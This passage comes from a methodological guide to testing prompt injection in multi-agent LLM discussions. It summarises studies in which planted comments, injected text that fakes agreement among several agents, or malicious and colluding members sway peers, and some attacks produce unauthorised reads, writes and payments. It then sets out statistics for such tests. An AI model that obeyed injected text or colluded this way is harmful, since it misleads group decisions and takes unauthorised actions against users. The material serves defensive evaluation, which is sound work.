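One step on the seven-point scale is 0.33, so the comments for recall moved the first agent by about half a step on average and the third by about a quarter of a step. The first handoff removed 39% of the shift, and the second removed 26% of what remained. The third agent's shift was still statistically significant, so the study does not show that the influence would disappear in a longer chain. When all three agents saw the comments, the average shift in the second and third was 0.032 higher.

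The comments against recall had a weaker effect, but only that set went through an extra quality filter, so the difference does not show that the models are harder to push in that direction.

The shift shrank because agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from what its model had concluded from the official evidence alone. The agent changed the stance in 42% of those handoffs, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own conclusion. Agents kept the stance unchanged more often when it came from another copy of the same model (76%) than from a different model (53%).

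The prompt probably encouraged this independence, because it presented the previous agent's judgement as "for reference only" and instructed the reader to form its own from the evidence. A debate program that prompts agents to reconsider their answers after reading the others' answers might preserve more of the shift.

### Influence without borrowed claims

The researchers also varied what each agent passed on. The average shift in the second and third agents was +0.097 when agents passed on everything, +0.067 when they passed on only the reason, and +0.021 when they passed on only the stance and confidence. Most of the influence evidently came through the written reasons. But a reason can also state a verdict, so the test does not show that the arguments themselves persuaded the next agent.

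These reasons rarely repeated the comments. A separate GPT-4.1 judge found a claim from the comments in only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons. The answers with the other 274 reasons (95.1%) still shifted by +0.147 on average. If both percentages refer to the 288 chains, the 14 answers that did repeat a claim must have shifted by about +0.64 on average to produce the overall average of +0.171, and they would account for less than a fifth of the total shift. An auditor who searched the reasons for claims from the comments would therefore catch some of the most strongly influenced answers but miss most of the influence. Searching for a canary has a similar limitation, because it misses paraphrased orders.

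The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the comments worked through tone rather than argument. They base it on the agents' reasons becoming more negative, but an agent that turns against a politician will also tend to write about that politician more negatively, so the tone may be a result of the change in opinion instead of its cause. They also told the judge to ignore points that an agent could have drawn from the official evidence, so the test would miss the effect of a comment that only directed attention to a real failing.

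### A baseline that changed the finding

When the researchers measured the effect against matched chains without comments, they found no significant difference between the nine arrangements of models, or between different orders of the same three models. Both differences were significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001) when they measured it against each agent's own conclusion from the official evidence.

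Suppose, for example, that an agent working alone scores a case −0.10. After reading a predecessor that opposes the recall, it scores the case −0.30 if no agent has seen any comments, and −0.20 if the predecessor has seen comments in favour. The effect of the comments is the difference from the matched chain without them, a shift of 0.10 in favour of the recall. Comparing −0.20 with the solo score instead gives a shift of 0.10 against the recall, because that comparison also includes the ordinary influence of one agent on another, which varies with the models involved.

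The tester in the supplier example should therefore compare attacked discussions with clean discussions among the same agents, not with what each agent says alone. The figures for passing on only reasons or only stances lack this comparison because the researchers ran no clean chains in those formats.

The average shift in the second and third agents was +0.079 in mixed chains and +0.116 in chains of one model. This difference was not significant, but that is weak evidence that mixing models has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.023 to +0.098, so mixing could still reduce the shift moderately.

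The shift depended more clearly on which model read the comments. Claude shifted by +0.28, GPT-4.1 by +0.17 and Gemini by +0.07, though Gemini's shift was not significant by itself. Comments with a more extreme tone produced about twice the shift of milder ones, and showing fifty comments instead of ten reduced the shift. The study covered one political topic, in one language, with a single random seed. It did not test an attacker who designs a message to persist through the chain.

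### Discussions that spread the damage

Other experiments found much larger effects on peers. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split news stories and moral dilemmas into short factual statements and gave each agent a starting opinion and some of the statements. The agents then discussed the issue for three rounds. In one test on news stories, a malicious agent had only a false version of the story, written by GPT-5, and argued against the other agents' position.

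By the end, the false version appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs and in the conclusions of 37.4% of the truthful agents. Of the groups that picked it up early, only 12.6% later dropped it. GPT-4.1, which played the agents, recognised every false version when it had the full article. But no truthful agent had the full article, and much of what they had was lost in discussion. In ordinary discussions of news stories without a malicious member, groups lost 67.8% of the critical facts in three rounds when every agent read every other agent's answers. Agents that revised their answers alone lost 19.2%.

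Wan and colleagues also report that the malicious member reduced the share of critical facts retained from 46.5% to 19.3%. However, the 46.5% figure is for moral dilemmas and the corresponding figure for news stories is 32.2%, so the true reduction is probably smaller. The rates for the false version may also be too high, because the model that checked for it counted partial statements and implications, and the false versions stayed close to the real stories. Running the same check on discussions without the malicious member would show how often it gives false positives.

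Planted text can also greatly reduce a group's accuracy by making one agent look like several. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) injected text into what one of four agents read. The text made that agent ignore its peers and write its message as though several agents had reached the same wrong answer. The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on arithmetic problems of one difficulty level, and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. The attack also worked when it targeted one agent in a group of six.

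Some of this loss may have come from losing a good member. The attacked agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in a group that also included a weaker model, moonshot-v1-32k. Groups made up only of the weaker model were much less accurate even without an attack. In a group of identical agents, a similar attack reduced accuracy on logical fallacies from 94% to 78%, a smaller fall, though with a different model. To measure how much of the loss comes from losing a good member, a tester could add runs in which the attacked agent says nothing. Most of the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 questions.

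The injected text described the invented agents as highly regarded. Cui and Du did not test the effect of this description separately, but it may have been small. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), when a peer had a poor record, presenting it as a professor did not detectably increase its influence on any of three models.

A member trained to mislead can also sway a majority vote. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put one such insider in a debate with three honest agents based on Qwen3.5-9B. It used 400 difficult multiple-choice questions and ran each debate three times. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 69.1% to 25.6%. The insider's own vote did not count, so the whole fall is a peer effect. In a second task, in which agents had to agree on a position along a line, the insider reduced the rate of agreement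 from 45.8% to 14.0%.

This insider had been trained against a model that imitated the honest agents, and it tested several candidate messages on that model before sending one. An untrained model in the same role reduced the honest agents' accuracy only to 61.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from training and planning, which an agent that has only read a planted passage doesn't have.

A group is also vulnerable when a representative consults its peers and then decides alone, because any effect the peers have on the representative's decision is an effect on the group's decision. In addition to the declines in accuracy described earlier, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* found that appeals to credibility or logic could sway the representative further, depending on the context.

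### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

In *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues found that debate could either reduce or increase the success of an attack. They compared five debating agents with one agent facing the same attack and calculated an amplification factor:

amplification factor = attack's rate in the group ÷ attack's rate against a single agent

A factor below 1 means the group absorbs some of the attack, and a factor above 1 means the group amplifies it. When three of the five agents had fabricated documents in their databases, the factor for wrong answers was 0.74. When the attack came through files and emails in a simulated workspace, the factor for unauthorised reads and writes was between 1.22 and 3.00, depending on the attacker's goal.

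However, the factor can exceed 1 even if discussion does not spread the attack, because an unauthorised read counts if any one of the five agents makes it. When the attacker wanted an unauthorised read, the group's rate was 96.4% and the factor was 1.93, so a single agent's rate must have been about 50%. If five agents each had a 50% chance of making the read and never spoke to one another, at least one would make it in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of tasks. For the attacker's three other goals, the same calculation gives a rate higher than the group's actual one. The calculation is rough because some tasks are riskier than others, but it shows why the comparison needs a control group of five agents that do not talk. Discussion can still spread an action, as in the case described earlier, where support for an unauthorised payment grew from two agents to all five.

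Liu and colleagues also tested malicious members. When three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the group's decision changed from right to wrong in 28.3% of the tasks it had got right without an attack. Three colluding agents would have won every majority vote, but here an orchestrator weighed the arguments and made the decision. When GPT-6 Astra played all the roles, the rate was 3.28%.

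Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the effect on the group was much larger than the measured effect on peers. But agents can also be influenced without switching to a wrong answer. In one debate about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents first answered *Avatar* but ended up calling the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then followed the three colluders, who all named another film.

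### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why an injected opinion shrank in one and spread in others.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | What the other agents could check it against | Who heard the exposed or malicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* | Ten comments read by the first agent | The full official evidence | The next agent, once |
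| Cui and Du | Text read by one agent | Their own solutions | All other agents, every round |
| Wan and colleagues | One member throughout | Parts of the article | All other agents, every round |
| Ju and colleagues | One trained member throughout | Their own knowledge | All other agents, every round |
| Liu and colleagues, colluding agents | Three of five members throughout | Documents they could search | All other agents, in one round |

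The difference between planted text and a malicious member is probably the most important one when applying these results to prompt injection. An agent that has read a planted passage still has its user's task and the rest of the evidence, and the other agents may persuade it to drop its new opinion. A malicious member is instructed to mislead, so it can answer objections and will not change its position. Its success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how well a planted passage would work.

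An exposed agent is not always clearly different from a malicious member. The text used by Cui and Du ordered the exposed agent to ignore its peers, which made it almost a malicious member. The tester can tell which of the two agent 1 more closely resembles by checking whether it repeats the attacker's case in round 2 and whether it returns to its earlier view after hearing from the others.

An attack's effect also depends on which agents communicate with each other. In a chain, the exposed agent speaks once, to one reader. In the agreement task used by Ju and colleagues, the insider did the most damage when it was connected to every honest agent, less when it was connected to two, and none when it was connected to one. But a chain that weakens an attack can also lose accurate information. Wan and colleagues found that chains of GPT-4.1 agents discussing news stories lost 72.7% of the critical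 facts, slightly more than groups in which every agent read all the others' messages.

Access to evidence could explain much of the rest of the difference. Agents in the Taiwanese recall cases could consult the full official record, while the truthful agents in the news discussions had only parts of the article. Agents 2 to 5 in the supplier example fall between the two. They have the supplier's delivery record but not the inspection report, so they can check a claim about late deliveries but not one about a failed inspection.

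The studies also measure different things. A shift of 0.078 on an opinion scale might change few votes, while a single unauthorised payment counts as a complete success for the attacker. The effect could also depend on whether the injection agrees with the model's own leaning. Wan and colleagues found that the group's final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the pattern of communication. Discussion may therefore weaken an injection that goes against the model's leaning and preserve one that agrees with it. The mirrored passage described earlier could test this.

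*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* kept the ten comments the same while changing who saw them and what each agent passed on, but it tested only chains and gave every agent the full evidence. The explanations for the differences between studies therefore remain guesses. A tester could settle some of them by running the same passage in a chain and in a full debate, and varying whether peers can check its claims.

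### From individual votes to a majority

In a majority vote, the size of the group effect depends on how often the exposed agent's vote is decisive. "Reject" needs three votes out of five, so agent 1 decides the outcome only when its four peers split two against two. Let a be agent 1's chance of voting "reject" and p the chance for each peer. If all the votes are independent:

P(two peers vote "reject") = 6 × p² × (1 − p)²

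P(three or four peers vote "reject") = 4 × p³ × (1 − p) + p⁴

P("reject" wins) = P(three or four peers) + a × P(two peers)

When p is 30%, the peers split evenly in 26.5% of discussions, and three or four of them vote "reject" in 8.4%. If a is also 30%, "reject" wins 8.4 + 0.3 × 26.5 = 16.3% of the time. If the passage raises a to 50% while p stays at 30%, "reject" wins 21.6% of the time. A direct effect of 20 points on one agent therefore raises the group's rate of "reject" decisions by only 5.3 points.

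The effect is much larger if agent 1 also influences its peers, for example if its messages raise each peer's chance of voting "reject" from 30% to 40%. The two live copies of agent 1 let the tester separate this influence from the effect of agent 1's own vote.

| Copy whose messages the peers read | Copy whose vote counts | "Reject" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Control | 16.3% |
| Control | Attacked | 21.6% |
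| Attacked | Control | 28.3% |
| Attacked | Attacked | 35.2% |

The whole attack adds 18.9 points. Agent 1's vote alone adds 5.3, and its messages alone add 12.0. The remaining 1.6 points arise because the peers split evenly more often under the attack, so agent 1's vote is decisive more often. The messages added more than the vote because they moved four peers, even though each peer moved only half as far as agent 1.

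### Votes that depend on one another

The calculation assumes that the agents' votes are independent, which is unlikely when the agents have read the same brief and had two rounds of discussion. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, the agents' opinions became more alike with each round.

In the extreme case, the four peers always vote together. If they choose "reject" 30% of the time, then "reject" wins 30% of the time however agent 1 votes, so agent 1's vote has no direct effect on the decision. If agent 1's messages raise the peers' rate to 40%, the group effect is 10 percentage points instead of 18.9.

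Agent 1's vote may also be correlated with its peers' votes. Suppose that in attacked runs each peer votes "reject" 60% of the time when agent 1 does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Agent 1 still votes "reject" in 50% of these runs and each peer in 40%, but "reject" now wins 42.4% of the time instead of 35.2%. Such a correlation could arise if agent 1 argues against the supplier mainly in the runs where the passage has persuaded it.

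Differences between suppliers have a similar effect even if the agents never influence one another. If all peers reject the same half of the suppliers 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, each peer's average is still 30%. But with agent 1 at 30%, "reject" wins 22.2% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the peers reject every supplier 30% of the time.

The tester should therefore count how often "reject" wins in complete discussions and use the formula only for comparison. If "reject" wins in 42% of attacked runs and the formula gives 35%, the 7-point difference comes from links between the votes or from chance, and the average votes alone would not have revealed it. The formula does not apply if an orchestrator makes the decision, because the orchestrator can side with a minority. The tester then has to run the orchestrator on the final messages from both attacked and clean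 discussions.

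## Choosing the number of runs and stating the uncertainty

Figures such as agent 1's 30% and 50% are estimates from a limited number of runs, although the calculations so far have used them as if they were exact. With too few runs, chance can hide a real shift or produce a false one, so the tester has to decide in advance how many discussions to run and how many different cases to cover.

### Why one run per case misleads

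Testers often run each case only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt the same 500 software repairs ten times to see how much the results varied. Depending on the model and set-up, the share of successful repairs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run ended with a broken patch and the second with a working one.

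A single run also doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by trying again. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five attacker goals. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. About a fifth of the attacks therefore failed all 25 times, which would almost never happen if every attempt had a 57% chance of success, so the agent must have been far more resistant in some cases than in others. One run per case can't distinguish cases in which the agent nearly always obeys from cases in which it obeys about half the time.

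### Replaying an agent from the moment it reads the injection

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They asked whether an agent's response to an injection is already settled when it reads the text or depends on what it writes afterwards. Their five-step method used the four AgentDojo environments.

1. Record an episode in which the agent reads an injection.
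2. Replay the recorded tool calls up to the point where the injected text first enters the agent's context, and check that the context matches the original exactly.
3. Let the agent continue freely from there to the end of the episode, and repeat this several times (usually eight times without extended reasoning and four times with it).
4. Score each continuation 1 if the agent takes a harmful action containing the attacker's details, such as an account number, and 0 if it does not.
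5. Compare the variation between starting points with the variation among continuations from the same starting point.

Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys from starting point s, and let m be the average of p(s) over all starting points. The read-time share, V, is the part of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection:

V = variance of p(s) between starting points ÷ [m × (1 − m)]

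Suppose an agent obeys in half of all continuations. If it always obeys from half of the starting points and never from the rest, V is 1. If it has a 50% chance of obeying from every starting point, V is 0. If it obeys 90% of the time from half of them and 10% from the rest, the variance is 0.16 and V is 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64. The attack success rate is 50% in all three cases. (With only four or eight continuations, chance alone makes the starting points look different, so Jia and colleagues subtract the expected effect of chance from the variance.)

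For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, V was 0.91. When the model reasoned before acting, V fell to 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the size of the drop was 0.22 to 0.38. The two modes used different sampling settings, but this did not explain the drop. In the banking environment, using the reasoning-mode settings with reasoning turned off changed V by only 0.01.

The table shows the results for five models. All of them started from episodes recorded with Qwen3-8B.

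| Model and environments | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on | V, off | V, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

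Reasoning made the two Qwen models more resistant but raised the success rate against Nemotron and Gemini. Part of Nemotron's rise could reflect better tool use, and a competence test would show whether it does. The fall in V is less certain for Qwen3-14B and Gemini than for Qwen3-8B, because their intervals include zero.

The change in V also depended on the attack's wording. In the banking environment, V fell by 0.25 when the injection was disguised as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent has a real conflict to think through when an order seems to come from the user, but they did not test this.

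To see when the outcome is settled, they cut the agent's reasoning short at several points and let it continue from each one. They did this for banking cases in which Qwen3-8B obeyed only some of the time. Combined with V, the results imply that 66% of the variation in the banking environment was fixed at reading, 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning and 87% after 70%.

### How often reruns disagree

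Two runs from the same starting point gave the same result in 90% to 99% of cases for the Qwen, Nemotron and Llama models without reasoning. With reasoning, the range for the Qwen models and Nemotron was 65% to 94%, so reruns disagreed up to 35% of the time. The expected rate of disagreement follows from V and the average success rate:

disagreement = 2 × (1 − V) × m × (1 − m)

For Nemotron with reasoning, this gives 2 × 0.70 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 35%. The formula also explains why Qwen3-8B's reruns agreed 94% of the time in the office workspace even though V was only 0.46 there. The attack succeeded in just 6% of runs, so most pairs of runs agreed because it failed in both.

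A tester can label a case "usually obeys" or "usually resists" by taking the majority result of several runs. Jia and colleagues calculate that, for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, a label with a 90% chance of being right requires 1 run per case in the office workspace, 3 in banking, 7 in Slack and 11 in travel. Nemotron requires 17 in banking. Small differences between averages are also unreliable. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate in the travel environment by 4.6 points, but a comparison with one run per case would show a rise 14% of the time.

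The study tested single agents, so applying its findings to a deliberation is an inference. After agent 1 reads the report, its own reasoning, its peers' replies and two further rounds of voting can all vary, so the group's decision is probably less settled at that point than a single agent's action would be. But *Who Convinced Whom?* reports that agents often settle on a new answer as soon as they read their peers' messages. When the researchers forced an answer at that point from agents that went on to change their answers, it already matched the final answer in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% for agents that changed their answers while reflecting alone.

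The tester can measure V for the supplier example by saving the discussion when agent 1 reads the report, then rerunning everything that follows, including the other agents' messages. The tester scores each rerun by whether the group rejects the supplier.

### Votes within a discussion

Five votes from one discussion carry less information than five votes from separate discussions, because the agents have read the same brief and one another's arguments. Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

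design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of votes in each group and ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. With five votes per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 1,000 votes from 200 groups therefore carry as much information as about 333 independent votes. A margin of error calculated as if all 1,000 were independent is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

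A correlation of 0.5 between votes is realistic. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages, and the number of positive votes per package had 3.1 times the variance expected from independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.52, which makes the five votes equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Part of that correlation is harmless, because models should agree on packages that are clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, but it still widens the margin of error when generalising to new packages.

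Discussion can make the correlation much stronger. According to *Who Convinced Whom?*, three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone for as long.

Larger groups do little to help, because a group is never worth more than 1 ÷ ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between its agents' votes. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two, however many agents take part. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used the variety of answers from debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B to estimate limits of about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on arithmetic. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the agents' answers already had a correlation of about 0.97 before any debate, so debate is not the only cause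 of the correlation.

In the supplier example, this correction applies to the peer effect but not to agent 1's vote shift, because agent 1 casts only one final vote per discussion. With the same correlation, the design effect for four peers is 2.5, so their 800 votes in 200 discussions provide as much information as 320 independent votes. The simplest solution is to calculate one number per discussion, such as the share of peers that vote "reject", and treat the discussion as the unit of analysis.

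### More cases or more reruns

Reruns of the same case are also correlated, and the correlation between them is V. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same quantity, called the intraclass correlation, as a measure of how consistent an agent is across repeated trials. The design effect therefore shows how much reruns are worth:

value of k reruns = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × V]

Eight runs of one case give about as much information as 1.5 independent runs when V is 0.62, and as 1.1 when V is 0.91. If the tester can do 200 runs in total, running 200 cases once each gives 200 independent runs, while running 25 cases eight times each gives the equivalent of only 37, even at the lower value of V.

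The advice to run each case up to 11 times is meant to show how an agent responds to a particular case, for example which of the 20 passages works best. Adding new cases makes the average more precise. A sensible compromise is to use many cases and rerun a sample of them to estimate V.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a plan that overlooked this difference. The researchers planned two runs of each of 36 programming tasks, which gave 72 pairs per model. They treated the pairs as independent and calculated that 72 were enough to compare average scores but not how often the code was correct. They later made the task the unit of analysis, so the original calculation no longer applied. They note that more tasks would have raised the chance of detecting an effect, while more reruns would not.

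Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree more, but it can increase the variation between cases, which reruns cannot reduce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that it can turn moderate differences between cases into extreme ones, and in his example this variation triples. An agent that obeys the injection 60% of the time in a given case may, at a lower temperature, obey it every time.

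### What to resample

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. A program draws units at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data contained, then recalculates the vote shift. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The right unit depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw.

| Conclusion about | Unit to resample |
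|---|---|
| These agents, this supplier and these 20 passages | Whole discussions, separately for each passage |
| Other suppliers | Suppliers, each with all its discussions |
| Other passages written with the same techniques | Passages, each with all its discussions |

Individual votes are never the right unit of analysis, and matched attacked and control runs should stay together. To generalise to both new suppliers and new passages, a tester has to account for variation in both. One option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for AI benchmarks.

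Allowing for correlation between results for the same passage can widen the interval considerably. Suppose the tester uses each of the 20 passages in ten discussions, and results for the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so for a conclusion about new passages, the 200 discussions give only as much information as about 71 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error about three times as large on one reading test and 10% larger on another.

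Twenty passages is also a small sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, passages), because with fewer the standard correction tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The four techniques are far too few to support a conclusion about techniques in general.

### How many groups a comparison needs

Testers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the control and attacked runs, the number of independent groups needed in each arm of the experiment is approximately:

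groups per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For agent 1's shift from 30% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.20² = 90. The table shows the results for the other comparisons in the supplier example.

| Comparison | Expected rates of "reject" | Groups per arm |
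|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, clean and attacked | 30% and 50% | About 90 |
| Agent 1, placebo and attacked | 33% and 50% | About 130 |
| Agent 1, clean and placebo | 30% and 33% | About 3,800 |
| Majority, if only agent 1's vote changes | 16.3% and 21.6% | About 860 |
| Majority, if agent 1's messages also sway its peers | 16.3% and 35.2% | About 80 |

Small shifts take many groups to detect because the difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of groups needed. Each discussion takes at least 15 model calls, so 860 groups in each of two arms would take at least 25,800. The tester doesn't know beforehand whether agent 1 will sway its peers, and an experiment with 90 groups per arm could easily miss a majority shift of five points. The safest approach is to decide what size of shift would matter to the company and run enough groups to detect it.

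Matched pairs can reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier example, 26% of pairs had agent 1 voting "reject" only in the attacked run, and 6% had it voting "reject" only in the clean run. The variance of the difference is then 0.26 + 0.06 − 0.20² = 0.28, compared with 0.46 for unmatched runs, so about 55 pairs are enough to detect the 20-point shift. With 200 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from 13 to 27 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to between 11 and 29 points. Pairing helps only if the cases differ, for example because some suppliers are clearly worse than others.

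These figures also assume that each attacked run uses a different passage. With ten runs per passage and a design effect of 2.8, detecting agent 1's shift would take about 250 attacked runs, but 90 clean runs would still be enough. *evalci* (2026), a free programming library, does the basic calculation and can also run simulations for cases that are not independent.

### What zero successes mean

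An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed in practice. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

If an attack succeeds in 0 of 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit. Many of the zeros for Claude models in the canary and injection-depth studies came from 20 runs each. For larger samples with no successes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs.

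The usual formula for a margin of error fails when every result is zero, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since resampling zeros produces only zeros. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends exact or Bayesian methods for small samples, and the calculation above uses an exact method.

The formula should count only runs in which the passage reached the agent. If it did so in 11 of 20 runs and there were no attempts, the upper limit on the attempt rate when the passage is delivered is 24%. Repeated runs of the same case also add less information than independent runs. Jia and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning twice from each of 30 starting points and saw no successes in 60 runs. The upper limit is 4.9% if all 60 runs were independent, but 9.5% if the second run from each starting point added no information.

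Even a low success rate matters if the attacker can try many times. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. The limit also applies only to the passages tested.

### Fixing the claims in advance

A tester who measures votes, private probabilities, attempts and group decisions for several models will probably find something that looks significant. If none of 20 independent comparisons has a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. The tester can reduce this risk by naming one main comparison before the first run and correcting the others for multiple comparisons. Holm's method is one such correction, and it requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

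Jia and colleagues wrote down four claims and the criteria for judging them before they ran their experiments. Two claims held and two failed, including a prediction that cheap monitoring models would detect early in an agent's reasoning whether it was going to obey. They reported all four results and labelled the analyses they added later as exploratory.

For the supplier example, the tester could choose agent 1's round-3 vote shift, compared with the placebo, as the main result. The plan should also fix the number of groups and the rules for excluding runs. Otherwise, the tester might stop as soon as the result looks significant, which makes false alarms more likely.

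The table lists what a report on the experiment should state.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Share of attacked runs in which the whole passage entered the agent's context, and whether the tester forced delivery |
| Attempts | Attempt rate given delivery, with the rule for counting malformed calls |
| Completions | Share of attempts that took effect, and the overall attack success rate |
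| Competence | Success rate when the user openly requests the same action |
| Vote shift | Difference from clean and placebo runs, separately for the exposed agent and its peers |
| Stance shift | The same differences for private probabilities, with the question's wording and timing |
| Group outcome | How often the attacker's option wins in attacked and control runs, and the rule for combining votes |
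| Controls | Each type of control, the number of runs, and what stayed the same |
| Number of groups | Discussions, suppliers, passages and reruns of each, counted separately |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for every main figure, the unit of resampling, and an upper limit for every zero |
| Model versions | Exact version, dates of the runs, temperature and reasoning setting for every agent |
| Claims fixed in advance | The main comparison, planned number of groups and exclusion rules, with all results, including failed predictions |
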